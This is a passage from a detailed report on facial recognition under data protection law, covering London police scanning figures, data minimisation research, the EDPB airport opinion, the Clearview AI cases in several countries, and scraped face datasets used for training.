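The published results from London are much better than those in the example on errors. The Metropolitan Police scanned over 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). In the calendar year 2025, it scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests (South East Londoner, *Live facial recognition*), with 12 false alerts (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). The force also tried cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, in south London, and published the results in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Railway police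 in London ran a separate trial, which cost £320,000 according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

| Scanning | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per 100,000 faces | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | at most 20 | at least 5,000 |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 0.3 | 962 | about 3,100 |
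| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | over 3.5 million | 12 | 0.3 | 1,010 | about 3,500 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Railway police trial | over 500,000 | 1 | 0.2 | none directly from a match | – |

The three Metropolitan Police rows cover overlapping periods, so their figures cannot be added together. The number of faces is also larger than the number of people, because a commuter who passes the camera every day is counted each time.

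Arrests are an imperfect measure of success because a correct alert does not always lead to one. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The figures also do not show how many people on the watch list walked past without an alert.

False alerts were about thirty times rarer than in the example, and their consequences were mild. The software wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert. The minimisation case against live scanning in London therefore has to rest mainly on the roughly 3,000 scans behind each arrest, which would still take place if the software never made a mistake.

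The police can argue that the arrests justify these scans. More than a quarter of the arrests in the year to September 2025 concerned violence against women and girls. One woman arrested in Croydon had been wanted for more than 20 years over a 2004 assault case, so other methods had evidently not found her, though the police do not say how hard they had looked. The force also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same months a year earlier. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, this is weak evidence that the scanning caused the fall.

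Comparing Croydon with the railways is more useful for judging necessity, because scanning similar numbers of faces led to 173 arrests in Croydon and none directly on the railways. A regulator could require a force to estimate in advance how many faces it will scan per arrest, and to stop scanning in places where the results fall far short of the estimate. The force would then have to defend a number, though this would not settle how many scans are too many. Despite the weak results on the railways, London is expanding live facial recognition, according to Liang's headline.

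### When fairness calls for more faces

Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were black and the system was equally likely to falsely match anyone, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance that eight or more of the ten false matches were of black people. If a quarter were black, the chance would be about 1 in 2,400. The make-up of the watch list also matters, because a false match requires someone on the list who looks similar. The system deletes the biometric data of people who do not match, which protects them but leaves the force without a direct count of the people it scanned.

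The evidence of bias is firmer for the retrospective searches that British police run. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney acknowledged historical bias in the algorithm that forces across the UK use to search the Police National Database. She was disappointed that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

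Developers can reduce gaps in accuracy between groups by training the network on more faces from the groups it handles badly. If few of the training examples show older black women, the network may give two such women similar templates and then mistake one for the other. Developers then most want to collect the faces of the people who suffer most from false matches. A developer can therefore argue that its training data are not "adequate" until it has collected more faces, while a regulator insists that it limit the data to what is necessary. IBM gave fairness as a reason for assembling its Diversity in Faces dataset from photographs on the web.

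Data minimisation conflicts with a developer's need for more faces from particular groups, but the conflict is limited. The developer may be able to discard many near-duplicates from the groups its system already handles well, so the total need not grow. It can also recruit and pay volunteers instead of copying photographs. The extra faces are for training and testing, so the need for them is not a reason for police to scan more passers-by.

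### Whether less data means less risk

A typical facial recognition network converts a cropped colour image of 37,632 numbers, three for each pixel, into a template of 512 numbers. This reduces the amount of data by almost 99% but makes the person easier to search for.

Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey data minimisation methods in machine learning and would count such compact encodings among them. They sort methods by what they remove: whole people, some details of each person, or the original form of the data. Removing people leaves those who remain as exposed as before. They consider it naive to measure risk by counting the details an attacker can see, because the attacker can often infer a missing detail from the others. They prefer to measure how well actual attacks succeed, for example at recovering what the controller deleted or at linking a record to another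 database.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, ran attacks of this kind. They first turned the legal principle into an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖B‖ subject to J(B) − J(all) ≤ α

B is a grid with one cell for each detail about each person, marked "keep" or "remove", and ‖B‖ is the number of cells kept. J(B) is the error of a model trained on the kept data, and J(all) is the error of one trained on all the data. Both errors are measured on the full data. α is the loss of quality that the controller will accept, and the law does not set it. If a controller defines its purpose as the best possible performance and sets α at zero, every detail that improves the model becomes necessary. The formula then has the same circularity that the critics describe.

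The problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the researchers compared three approximate algorithms with three simpler methods: dropping whole columns of data, dropping random people, and dropping random cells. They used two datasets that contain no faces: the records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telephone marketing campaign, and 1,797 images of handwritten digits.

Most of the data could be removed with little loss of accuracy. A model trained on 18.75% of the bank data lost 2% in accuracy, and one trained on 6.25% lost 5%. When the team ran one algorithm five times on the bank data, removing three-quarters of the cells each time, no two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than 25.51%. Many different sets of data could therefore count as "necessary" for the same purpose, and a controller required to keep only what is necessary could justify keeping any of them.

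To measure the risk, the researchers imagined an attacker who holds the complete original records and tries to find each person in the reduced dataset. For each person, the attacker ranks the reduced records by likeness, and the score is the average of 1/rank for the right record. If the right record comes first for one person, second for another and fourth for a third, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. A score of 1 means the attacker's first guess is always right.

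With only about 20% of the digit data left, the score was still close to 1 for most of the algorithms. Dropping people at random reduced the risk roughly in line with the size of the dataset, since an attacker cannot find someone who is no longer in it. Dropping columns did little, because the remaining columns could still single people out. Deleting a detail did not always hide it, because many of the missing cells could be filled in from statistics about similar public data.

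A simple change cut the risk of finding someone in the digit data by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. The researchers told the algorithm to prefer removing details that take many different values, since these tend to single people out. They conclude that minimisation can protect privacy, but only if whoever carries it out aims to protect privacy as well as to reduce the amount of data. They also warn that minimisation tends to discard data that resemble the majority, which leaves minorities more exposed.

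The attacker in this experiment knows more than someone attacking bank records usually would, but that much knowledge is not unusual for faces, because a single search often finds a clear photograph of someone. Shortening a template from 512 numbers to 256 would therefore probably do little to protect the people in a gallery, while removing people from the gallery protects them from being found there. The most useful way for police to minimise data is to keep watch lists short.

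The bank experiment supports Biega and Finck's conclusion that data minimisation can still work in data-driven systems, at least in showing how much data a controller could give up. It gives less support to the assumption that giving up data makes people correspondingly safer.

### Deleting the faces that do not match

Police and retailers reply that they already minimise data where it matters. The Metropolitan Police immediately delete the biometric data of people who do not match anyone on the watch list. In Croydon, officers also drew up a new watch list no more than 24 hours before each deployment, deleted it afterwards, and switched the cameras on only when colleagues were on the street to respond.

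Deleting the templates of passers-by gives them real protection. A thief who breaks into the system next week will not find them, and nobody can search yesterday's crowd for a person who has become of interest today. Staab and colleagues list six points at which an attacker could get at the data, and in their terms deletion protects what the controller stores. It does not protect people from the controller itself, which has already had the template of every face. Passers-by have to trust the police force to keep deleting, and a change of policy or of a software setting could end the practice without their being able to tell from the street.

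Deletion also does not reduce the number of faces scanned. It is a good safeguard if the harm lies in later reuse, but not if, as the EDPB holds, a scan interferes with people's rights even when no match follows.

### Four designs for an airport

Minimisation has more effect where the person wants the system to recognise her. In February 2024 the French data protection authority asked the EDPB about airports that use facial recognition to speed passengers through security, baggage drop-off, boarding and lounges. The EDPB compared four designs, which differ mainly in where the template is stored and who can read it. It did not examine border control or whether passengers' consent would be valid.

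| Where the template is | Who holds the key | Comparison | How long it stays there | EDPB's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the passenger, for example on her phone | The passenger | With her own template | As long as she keeps it | Can comply |
| Airport database | The passenger | With her own template | For example, up to a year after her last flight | Can comply if the operator justifies the period |
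| Airport database | The airport | With all enrolled passengers | Typically 48 hours | Cannot comply |
| Cloud storage | The airline or its supplier | With all enrolled passengers | Possibly as long as she has an account | Cannot comply |

Even the two acceptable designs need further safeguards, and the operator must show that no less intrusive method would work as well. The EDPB found that a database holding templates for a year could be acceptable, but rejected one that deletes them after 48 hours. A thief who copied the first would get encrypted templates without the passengers' keys, whereas someone who broke into the second, which the airport can read, might be able to identify passengers elsewhere. The EDPB therefore gave more weight to who controls the data than to how much is stored or for how long.

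The EDPB also avoided the circular reasoning described earlier. If an airport defined its purpose as letting passengers walk through without taking anything out of their pockets, a central, readable database would be necessary. The EDPB instead took the purpose to be a smoother flow of passengers, and found that an airport could achieve a "similar result" less intrusively. The general part of the opinion had required alternatives to work "as effectively", but here the EDPB accepted a slightly less convenient method, which gave the necessity test some force.

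The opinion rules out facial recognition at some checkpoints. EU law does not require airlines to check at every point that the name on a boarding pass matches an identity document, and in some countries nobody does. In those cases, the EDPB considers a face check excessive because it would collect data that the airport now manages without. Airports must also keep passengers who have not enrolled out of the cameras' view, for instance with separate lanes. In *Facial recognition at airports*, EDPB chair Anu Talus urged the industry to choose less intrusive methods where possible.

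In September 2025 the opinion led the Italian data protection authority to order a halt to face boarding at Milan's Linate airport, where the operator stored passengers' templates centrally.

Police cannot copy the acceptable designs for passenger gates, because those designs depend on passengers who want to be recognised and bring their own template or key. Someone wanted for burglary won't cooperate, so the police need a template they can read themselves and must compare it with the face of everyone who passes.

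## Faces copied from the open web: the Clearview AI cases

Clearview AI, a company in New York, sells searches of a gallery that, unlike a short police watch list, can include anyone whose face its software detects on a public web page. *Clearview AI*, a profile on the trade news site Biometric Update, gives the gallery's latest stated size as more than 70 billion images. Data protection authorities in at least eight countries have found this collection of faces unlawful, but Clearview continues it. The cases show how far general data protection law can reach a company that has no office in the country and does not want to comply.

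### From a web page to a search result

*Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (Iyer, 2026), a judgment of British Columbia's highest court, describes the system in enough detail to follow one face through it. Suppose a football club in Leeds puts a team photograph on its website.

- Copying: Clearview's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, detects the faces and copies them along with the page's title, address and description.
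- Computing: the software turns each face into a template.
- Storing: Clearview keeps the images, templates and page details on its servers indefinitely.
- Searching: three years later, police in Denver upload a picture of a shoplifter. The software makes a template of it, looks for similar ones and returns the team photograph with a link to the club's page, where a caption names the players.

Clearview does not need to know the goalkeeper's name, because the police can find it by following the link. The technology copies a face in Leeds as readily as one in Denver, and Iyer calls it "completely indifferent to location".

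The 70 billion images show far fewer people, because many people appear in hundreds of pictures. At 2 kilobytes each, the templates would take up 140 terabytes, which would fit on seven large hard disks.

### Asking whether one is in the gallery

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the goalkeeper to ask Clearview what data it holds about him. Clearview cannot look him up by name and address because it files faces by template. It has to make a template from a photograph of him and run a search, as it would for the police. He must send a clear picture of his face to a company he distrusts so that it can check whether it already holds pictures of him.

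The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) counted this demand against Clearview in 2022 because it may have discouraged people from objecting. Clearview could partly avoid making the demand, because it stores the address of every page it copies from. The goalkeeper could send a link to his own profile and ask for everything taken from there, but that would not find the team photograph, which the club posted.

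Deletion raises the same difficulty. If Clearview erases all his pictures today, its crawler may find another tomorrow, and the company can recognise and discard the new one only if it has kept his template. Opting out of a face search engine therefore normally requires a permanent entry on a list of people who opted out.

Matthias Marx, a German computer scientist, sent Clearview a photograph in 2020 and learned that it had pictures of him. He complained to the Hamburg data protection authority, which told the company in January 2021 to delete his template. The authority did not tell Clearview to delete the photographs or the templates of anyone else in Germany. The French authority, the CNIL, later found that Clearview answered at most two access requests per person a year, limited its answers to data from the previous twelve months, and replied to some people only after they had written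 many times.

### Why public photographs are not free to use

Clearview's basic defence is that it collects only what anyone can see, but the GDPR has no general exemption for such data. Article 9 lifts its ban on processing special category data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the goalkeeper in the Leeds example published nothing. According to the EDPB's guidelines for police, even someone who publishes a photograph has not thereby published the template that software can extract from it.

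If Article 9 does not already prohibit Clearview's processing, the company still needs one of the six ordinary legal grounds. The Czech journalist Vlačihová points out in *60 miliard tváří* that only legitimate interests could apply, even in theory. The CNIL rejected that ground in 2021 because people could not reasonably have expected this use of their pictures. The Italian authority likewise held in 2022 that public access to a picture does not allow others to reuse it freely. Most people post photographs to present themselves to friends or employers, but Clearview used them to make strangers identifiable.

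Other authorities emphasised different breaches. The Greek case began with a woman who had asked for her data, and the authority found that Clearview had neither informed people nor answered her properly. The Dutch authority also applied Article 9. The ICO objected that Clearview had no process for deleting data. Australian law has no equivalent of legitimate interests for biometric data, so the OAIC considered in 2021 whether people had consented. It held that uploading a picture to social media does not mean agreeing to let an unknown third party collect it, and it considered covert collection on this scale unfair in itself.

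Clearview warrants stricter treatment than ordinary search engines, even though they also copy photographs without asking. In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the Court of Justice treated Google as a controller, allowed it to rely on legitimate interests, and required it to remove some results for a person's name on request. The same test justifies a stricter result for Clearview because its clients can start with a stranger's face, whereas someone who types a name into a search engine already knows the name. Clearview therefore removes the anonymity that people ordinarily have in the street.

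The defender can also point to the benefits of Clearview's gallery, which a US district court noted has helped to solve crimes and clear people who were wrongly accused. These are serious interests, but under the GDPR a private company cannot simply rely on the state's reasons for identifying suspects. In its 2023 judgment in *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that Meta could not justify collecting data by citing a wish to help police detect crime, because that aim was unrelated to its business. Clearview could answer that helping police is its business, but it would still have to explain why this requires the faces of everyone on the open web, when police are looking for almost none of them.

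### Expectations and habit

Goldenfein worries that a test based on people's expectations weakens as scraping spreads, and this concern applies to Clearview. After years of headlines and fines, more people expect the company to copy their pictures than did in 2021.

The *Meta* judgment supports the reply that reasonable expectations are not predictions. By 2023 nearly every Facebook user knew that the company used personal data to choose advertisements, but the Court held that users "cannot reasonably expect" this without their consent. Recital 47 of the GDPR also supports this reply, because it ties expectations to the person's "relationship with the controller". The goalkeeper has no relationship with Clearview, even if he has read about the company.

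This answers Goldenfein's argument in law, though perhaps not in practice. Regulators and judges also get used to what is around them, and a balancing test gives them room to become more lenient. So far they have not done so with Clearview, as the Dutch authority was no more lenient in 2024 than the CNIL had been three years earlier. Within the EU, then, the test constrained the company as intended, and there is little sign that the law is poorly suited to the case.

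### What the fines achieved

Vlačihová puts the European fines at about €107 million, and no authority is known to have received any of it.

| Authority | Fine | Order | Payment or compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2021 | None | Stop collecting faces in Australia and destroy those held | Clearview dropped its appeal in 2023; the regulator ended its pursuit in 2024 |
| British Columbia, 2021 | None | Make best efforts to stop collecting and to delete | Clearview said it could not comply; lost on appeal in February 2026 |
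| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Italy | No payment known |
| UK, 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting and delete data on UK residents | Court of Appeal judgment pending |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece | The authority failed to serve the decision on Clearview |
| France, 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in France | Clearview sent no proof of compliance, hence the second sum |
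| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | End the breaches or pay up to €5.1 million more | Clearview lodged no objection and called the decision "unenforceable" |

Clearview calls the Dutch decision unenforceable, and that is largely accurate. The company has no office or staff in the EU, and no bank account there that an authority could seize. It has not appointed a representative in the EU, as Article 27 of the GDPR requires, so even delivering documents to it is hard. New York's statute for enforcing foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties.

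The size of the fines would be a problem even if American courts enforced them. A retired judge who mediated Clearview's US litigation saw the company's accounts and attested that it could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. A fine of €30.5 million may therefore deter Clearview no more than a fine of €3 million would.

According to Biometric Update, Clearview claimed to have 20 billion images in March 2022, when Italy announced the first European fine. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* reports that the gallery had reached 50 billion by June 2024 and that police searches had doubled in a year to 2 million. The company does not say how many of the newer images show Europeans, but its crawler ignores location and has presumably kept collecting images of them.

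These are failures of enforcement, because the law applied and the authorities applied it strictly, but the company ignored their decisions. Authorities have done better against Clearview's customers, who cannot move abroad. In 2021 the Swedish authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used the service without authorisation. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could expect heavy fines for using it, and Clearview says it has no clients in the EU. European law has therefore kept Clearview out of the European market, but the company's database still contains European faces. A Greek student can turn up in a search by US Customs and Border Protection, which has a $225,000 contract for access, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

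Two efforts go further and target the people who run Clearview. In 2024 the Dutch authority said it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable for breaches they knew of and could have stopped. In October 2025 the Austrian organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers with prosecutors in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. A conviction would mainly affect managers who want to travel to Europe.

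### The British dispute over reach

In the UK, the parties have spent four years disputing whether the law applies to Clearview at all. Article 3(2)(b) of the GDPR covers a company outside the EU if its processing is "related to" monitoring people's behaviour in the EU. Article 2(2)(a) excludes activities outside the scope of EU law. The UK kept versions of both rules after Brexit.

The ICO fined Clearview in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal decided on appeal that the ICO had lacked the power to do either. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's clients monitored people's behaviour and that Clearview's own processing was related to that monitoring. But by then all the clients were foreign government bodies or their contractors. As the law firm Slaughter and May explains, the tribunal reasoned that the activities of foreign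 governments fall outside the scope of European law, and it treated Clearview's work for them in the same way.

The decision had the odd result that a company that sold British faces to British police would have had to obey the GDPR, while one that sold the same faces only to police abroad would not. The Upper Tribunal reversed it in October 2025. According to the official summary of the ruling, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025), the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control. It does not extend to a private company merely because its work overlaps with that of foreign states.

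The judges also read "monitoring" broadly. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data is enough if someone, possibly another controller, may later use them to profile a person. This reading fits Clearview's gallery, where the goalkeeper's pictures from ten years of public pages can show a searcher his friends, his church and the demonstrations he attended, even though no human being looked at them until the search.

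Clearview has appealed again. It denies that it monitors behaviour and argues that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had published no judgment by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the issues based on the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO. By that account, the outcome depends on up to three questions.

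- Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK? If so, it loses, because it claims no immunity for its own activities.
- If it does not, is its processing related to monitoring by its clients? If the answer is no, the UK GDPR does not apply and Clearview wins.
- If the processing is related to the clients' monitoring, does it escape the law because those clients are foreign states?

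Clearview has a reasonable point on the first question, since a camera pointed at someone's door is a more natural example of monitoring than a stored team photograph. That point may be harder to maintain as the product develops. Biometric Update reported in 2026 that the company had built an experimental AI tool that could follow a face search with automated research about the person found. On the last question, Clearview can say that a British regulator should not decide which tools American police may use, but the ICO's order concerns what a private company does with pictures of UK residents, and no police force abroad would have to answer to the ICO.

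If Clearview wins, the UK will have a gap in scope that only Parliament can close. If it loses, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether the company broke the law and whether the fine was right, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). If the tribunal upholds the fine, the ICO would have the same difficulty collecting it as its European counterparts.

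### The Canadian rulings

Canadian courts have had less trouble with territorial reach. After a joint investigation, the privacy commissioners of Canada, British Columbia, Alberta and Québec concluded in February 2021 that Clearview had broken the law in all their jurisdictions. The company had by then withdrawn from the Canadian market and argued that a province cannot regulate a business that has left. Iyer rejected this in February 2026 because Clearview still collects facial images of people in British Columbia, which alone gives it a "real and substantial connection" to the province. Her test does not require monitoring of behaviour, so it avoids the question that has occupied the British courts.

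Clearview had also told the commissioner, without giving a reason, that it could not stop collecting the faces of people in British Columbia. Yet it had agreed to do something similar in Illinois, where it was being sued. According to its court filings, it would skip photographs whose location data pointed to Illinois, servers with Illinois internet addresses, and web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". This filter is crude, since Clearview could still collect a photograph of a Chicago resident taken in Paris and would skip some photographs of tourists visiting Illinois from Texas. But the British Columbia order requires only "best efforts", so it is hard for Clearview to object that perfect compliance is impossible.

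The other dispute in Canada was over public data. Both provinces waive the consent requirement for personal information in a publication available to the public, and their regulations give magazines, books and newspapers as examples. British Columbia's Court of Appeal found that the commissioner had reasonably excluded social media from this exception. It also upheld his finding that a reasonable person would not consider Clearview's purpose appropriate.

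In Alberta, Justice Feasby also considered the narrow reading reasonable, but in May 2025 he held that it made the law unconstitutional. The law firm Torys (2025) reports that the definition restricted freedom of expression too broadly to be justified. A rule requiring consent for nearly everything people post would also cover ordinary search engines, which help the public find information. The judge therefore widened the exception by removing the reference to magazines, books and newspapers. He still accepted that the province could properly restrict Clearview in some circumstances, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King's Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025) notes.

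The Alberta ruling identifies a weakness in laws that depend on consent with a short list of exceptions. Such a law cannot easily distinguish an ordinary search engine from a face search engine, because both use personal information without asking for consent. A separate requirement of an appropriate purpose can distinguish them, as can the GDPR's balancing test. The matter may not be settled, since the Supreme Court of Canada has opened a file on the British Columbia case.

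### The American settlement

The United States has no general data protection statute that a nationwide regulator could apply to Clearview. People sued under state laws instead, and a federal court in Illinois combined the cases. BIPA gave the Illinois residents a strong claim. Residents of California, New York and Virginia relied on older laws, such as those against using someone's likeness commercially. Everyone else had only a claim for unjust enrichment, the principle that a person should not keep a benefit gained unfairly at another's expense.

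Because Clearview could not afford a large payment, the parties agreed to give the victims the equivalent of 23% of the company, to be paid when Clearview was sold or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or, until September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. In January 2024 the company was worth about $225 million, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million. Each Illinois resident would get ten times as much as someone outside the four named states, and each resident of the other three states would get five times as much. If every person in the country had claimed, an Illinois resident would have received roughly 70 cents and a Texan 7 cents, before lawyers' fees.

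The deal did not require Clearview to delete anything or stop collecting. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation that represented two objectors, argued that it effectively made the victims endorse the activity they had sued over, since they would earn more if Clearview prospered. A coalition of states wanted at least an opt-out for everyone in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

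On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court set the settlement aside, but for a narrower reason. Hamilton (2026) explained for the court in *In re: Clearview AI* that everyone who had approved the deal on the victims' behalf was from one of the four favoured states. Nobody had negotiated for the people who would get a single share. The lead lawyers had replaced all eight original representatives after they refused to agree. The case went back to the lower court, where the parties can negotiate again.

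The court saw no inherent problem with paying victims in equity or with letting Clearview continue its business unchanged. Hamilton observed that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. He was assessing a settlement and did not rule that the practices are lawful, but his remark illustrates the gap in the scope of American law. In most states, residents whose faces Clearview has copied have no data protection principle to invoke.

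Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, nevertheless changed Clearview more than all the European fines. The company's customers once included private businesses, such as the department store chain Macy's. In 2022, to settle a BIPA lawsuit by the ACLU, Clearview accepted a permanent court order not to give private parties access except in compliance with the Act. It has since sold only to government agencies and their contractors. Because Clearview is an American company, an American court can punish it for disobeying the order, a power no European authority has over it.

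### Laws that exempt what people publish

India's general data protection statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, leaves out much of what Clearview collects. Section 3 exempts personal data that the person herself has made publicly available, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. The Act gives the example of a blogger who posts her personal data on social media. Under the Act, anyone who copies that data needs no legal ground and does not have to tell her, regardless of what she might reasonably have expected.

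This exemption has a practical justification. It spares a small business that quotes a public post, or a researcher who studies thousands of them, from having to work out whether each author would mind. The author chose to publish the post and can take it down. That reasoning is weaker for faces, because deleting a photograph from a profile does not remove it from a gallery that already holds a copy.

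The exemption does not cover every face in a publicly posted photograph. Suppose a woman in Pune posts a portrait of herself on a public account, and her cousin posts a wedding photograph that shows them both. The portrait is exempt, and so is the cousin's face in the wedding photograph. But the Act still protects the woman's face in that photograph because she did not publish it. A crawler cannot detect who uploaded a picture or who agreed to the upload, and a company that copied both pictures would probably break the law by copying the wedding photograph. A court could also accept the EDPB's argument that a woman who publishes her portrait has not published a template of it. The Indian Act does not address this point.

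The Act's territorial scope is also narrow, covering processing outside India only in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. An earlier draft also covered profiling people in India from abroad, but the version Parliament passed does not. A foreign company that copies the faces of people in India and sells searches to police elsewhere is not offering those people goods or services, so the Act does not apply to it, regardless of who posted the photographs. The Act does not use the term "monitoring", whose meaning is being disputed in the British courts.

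A legislature can exempt public data without exempting face templates. California's privacy statute also exempts publicly available information, but not biometric information that a business collects about someone without her knowledge. If the Indian Act had a similar provision, anyone could still quote the blogger's post, but an Indian company that turned her portrait into a template would have to comply with the Act.

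## Using faces to train models

Clearview copies photographs so that its clients can find the people in them, but a developer may copy the same photographs only to train a facial recognition network. General data protection law covers the photographs while the developer holds them. However, most of its tests concern harm to the people pictured, and the training mainly affects the people whom the finished network will recognise.

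### Whether training is a specific purpose

Funta and Kohlenz (2026) argue in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR* that "machine learning" is too vague to count as a specified purpose, because nobody can predict what a model will find or what will follow from it. Their article is about retailers reusing customer data for recommendations and advertising, but much of the argument also applies to faces.

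They also divide machine learning into stages, and the purpose may change at each stage. Suppose the gym with 3,000 members sends its photographs and entrance footage to the supplier of its door software, which wants to improve its network.

- Training: the supplier uses images of 2,400 members to adjust the network's parameters.
- Validation: it uses images of another 300 to compare versions of the network and choose a threshold.
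- Testing: it measures the error rate on the last 300, whose faces the network has not yet processed.
- Application: the gym, and later the supplier's other customers, run the finished network on whoever comes to the door.

Funta and Kohlenz treat a purpose as new whenever it is not fully identical to the purpose of collection, even if the data stay the same. They would measure every stage against the gym's original purpose of checking membership cards. They hold that even if the new purpose passes the compatibility test, the supplier also needs its own legal ground. That point is disputed because, according to Recital 50 of the GDPR, compatible processing needs no separate ground.

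The objection to vagueness is weaker for faces than for shopping data. A retailer may not know what patterns it will find in its sales records, but the gym's supplier knows that its network will score how likely two faces are to belong to the same person. "Training a network to compare faces" describes that task fairly precisely, but it doesn't tell members where the network will be used. The same parameters can be used to control entry to a gym or to scan faces at a demonstration, and a supplier that licenses them widely may not know where they will be used either. A properly specified purpose would name the product and the kind of customer. A company with one product can do that, but the maker of a public dataset who gives it to anyone who asks can hardly do so.

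Treating validation as a separate purpose from training seems to add little except paperwork, because nothing changes for the gym's members between the two. The important change comes when the supplier stops improving the gym's entry system and starts building a product for football stadiums. Comparing each use with the original purpose catches that change, since stadium security has nothing to do with gym membership.

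### Where the faces came from

Much research on facial recognition has relied on datasets that universities and companies published for others to use. Goldenfein explains in *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* that a network that must work on surveillance footage needs pictures of people who are unaware of the camera, such as people walking about or looking at their phones. Some dataset makers therefore filmed people, while others copied photographs from the web.

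| Dataset | Source | Approximate size | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainwash (Stanford University) | Live webcam in a San Francisco café, 2014 | 12,000 images with 91,000 labelled heads | Withdrawn in June 2019 |
| Duke MTMC (Duke University) | Eight cameras on the campus, March 2014 | 2 million video frames of 2,700 people | Withdrawn in June 2019 |
| MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft) | Web pictures of public figures, 2016 | 10 million images of 100,000 people | Withdrawn in 2019 |
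| MegaFace (University of Washington) | Flickr | 4.7 million photographs of 670,000 people | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| Diversity in Faces (IBM) | Flickr | 1 million photographs | IBM left the general facial recognition business in June 2020 |

Developers used the two filmed datasets to train networks for different tasks. They used Brainwash for finding heads in a crowded room, and Duke MTMC for following one person from camera to camera by clothing and build as well as by face. Both tasks are useful in a surveillance system, although neither dataset trains a network to make face templates.

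Microsoft's "celebrities" included people who had written about surveillance, such as the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. MegaFace and Diversity in Faces both drew on a collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos that Yahoo released in 2014 under Creative Commons licences. These licences set out how others may use the photographer's copyrighted work, but they do not show that the people pictured agreed to anything. In 2019, *The New York Times* traced some of MegaFace's pictures to a mother who had put photographs of her children on Flickr in 2005.

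IBM added measurements of each face to the pictures it collected, such as the distances between features, and estimates of age, sex and skin colour, so that researchers could check whether their systems worked equally well for everyone. Those measurements gave Illinois residents a claim against IBM under BIPA, which excludes photographs but covers face geometry. Goldenfein points out that even winning that claim would not stop anyone from compiling photographs alone.

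### What withdrawal achieved

No regulator ordered these datasets to be withdrawn. Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, two artists who trace where such pictures come from and who uses them, drew attention to several of them. The *Financial Times* reported their findings in April 2019. Microsoft said that its site had been intended for academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had left. Carlo Tomasi, the Duke professor responsible for the campus recordings, apologised in the student newspaper. The university's ethics board had approved indoor filming with restricted access to the data, but his team had filmed outdoors and published the result.

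Withdrawing the datasets had a limited effect. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited Duke MTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or an older collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild. Copies of the two withdrawn datasets were still easy to find on other websites, as were versions that other researchers had cleaned, relabelled or cropped. Researchers went on using them in hundreds of papers after the originals were withdrawn. A cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M had become a standard training set for ArcFace, one of the most widely used methods of making templates.

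The Princeton researchers also found the licences confusing. A licence might limit a dataset to non-commercial research without making clear whether a company could use a network that someone else had trained on it. Their study describes the situation in 2021, but deleting an original still has no effect on existing copies.

When a controller erases someone's data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A university that let anyone download a dataset without registering has no list of recipients, so its own carelessness lets it rely on the exception. A rule requiring dataset makers to record who takes a copy would have made the duty workable.

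### Who answers for a dataset

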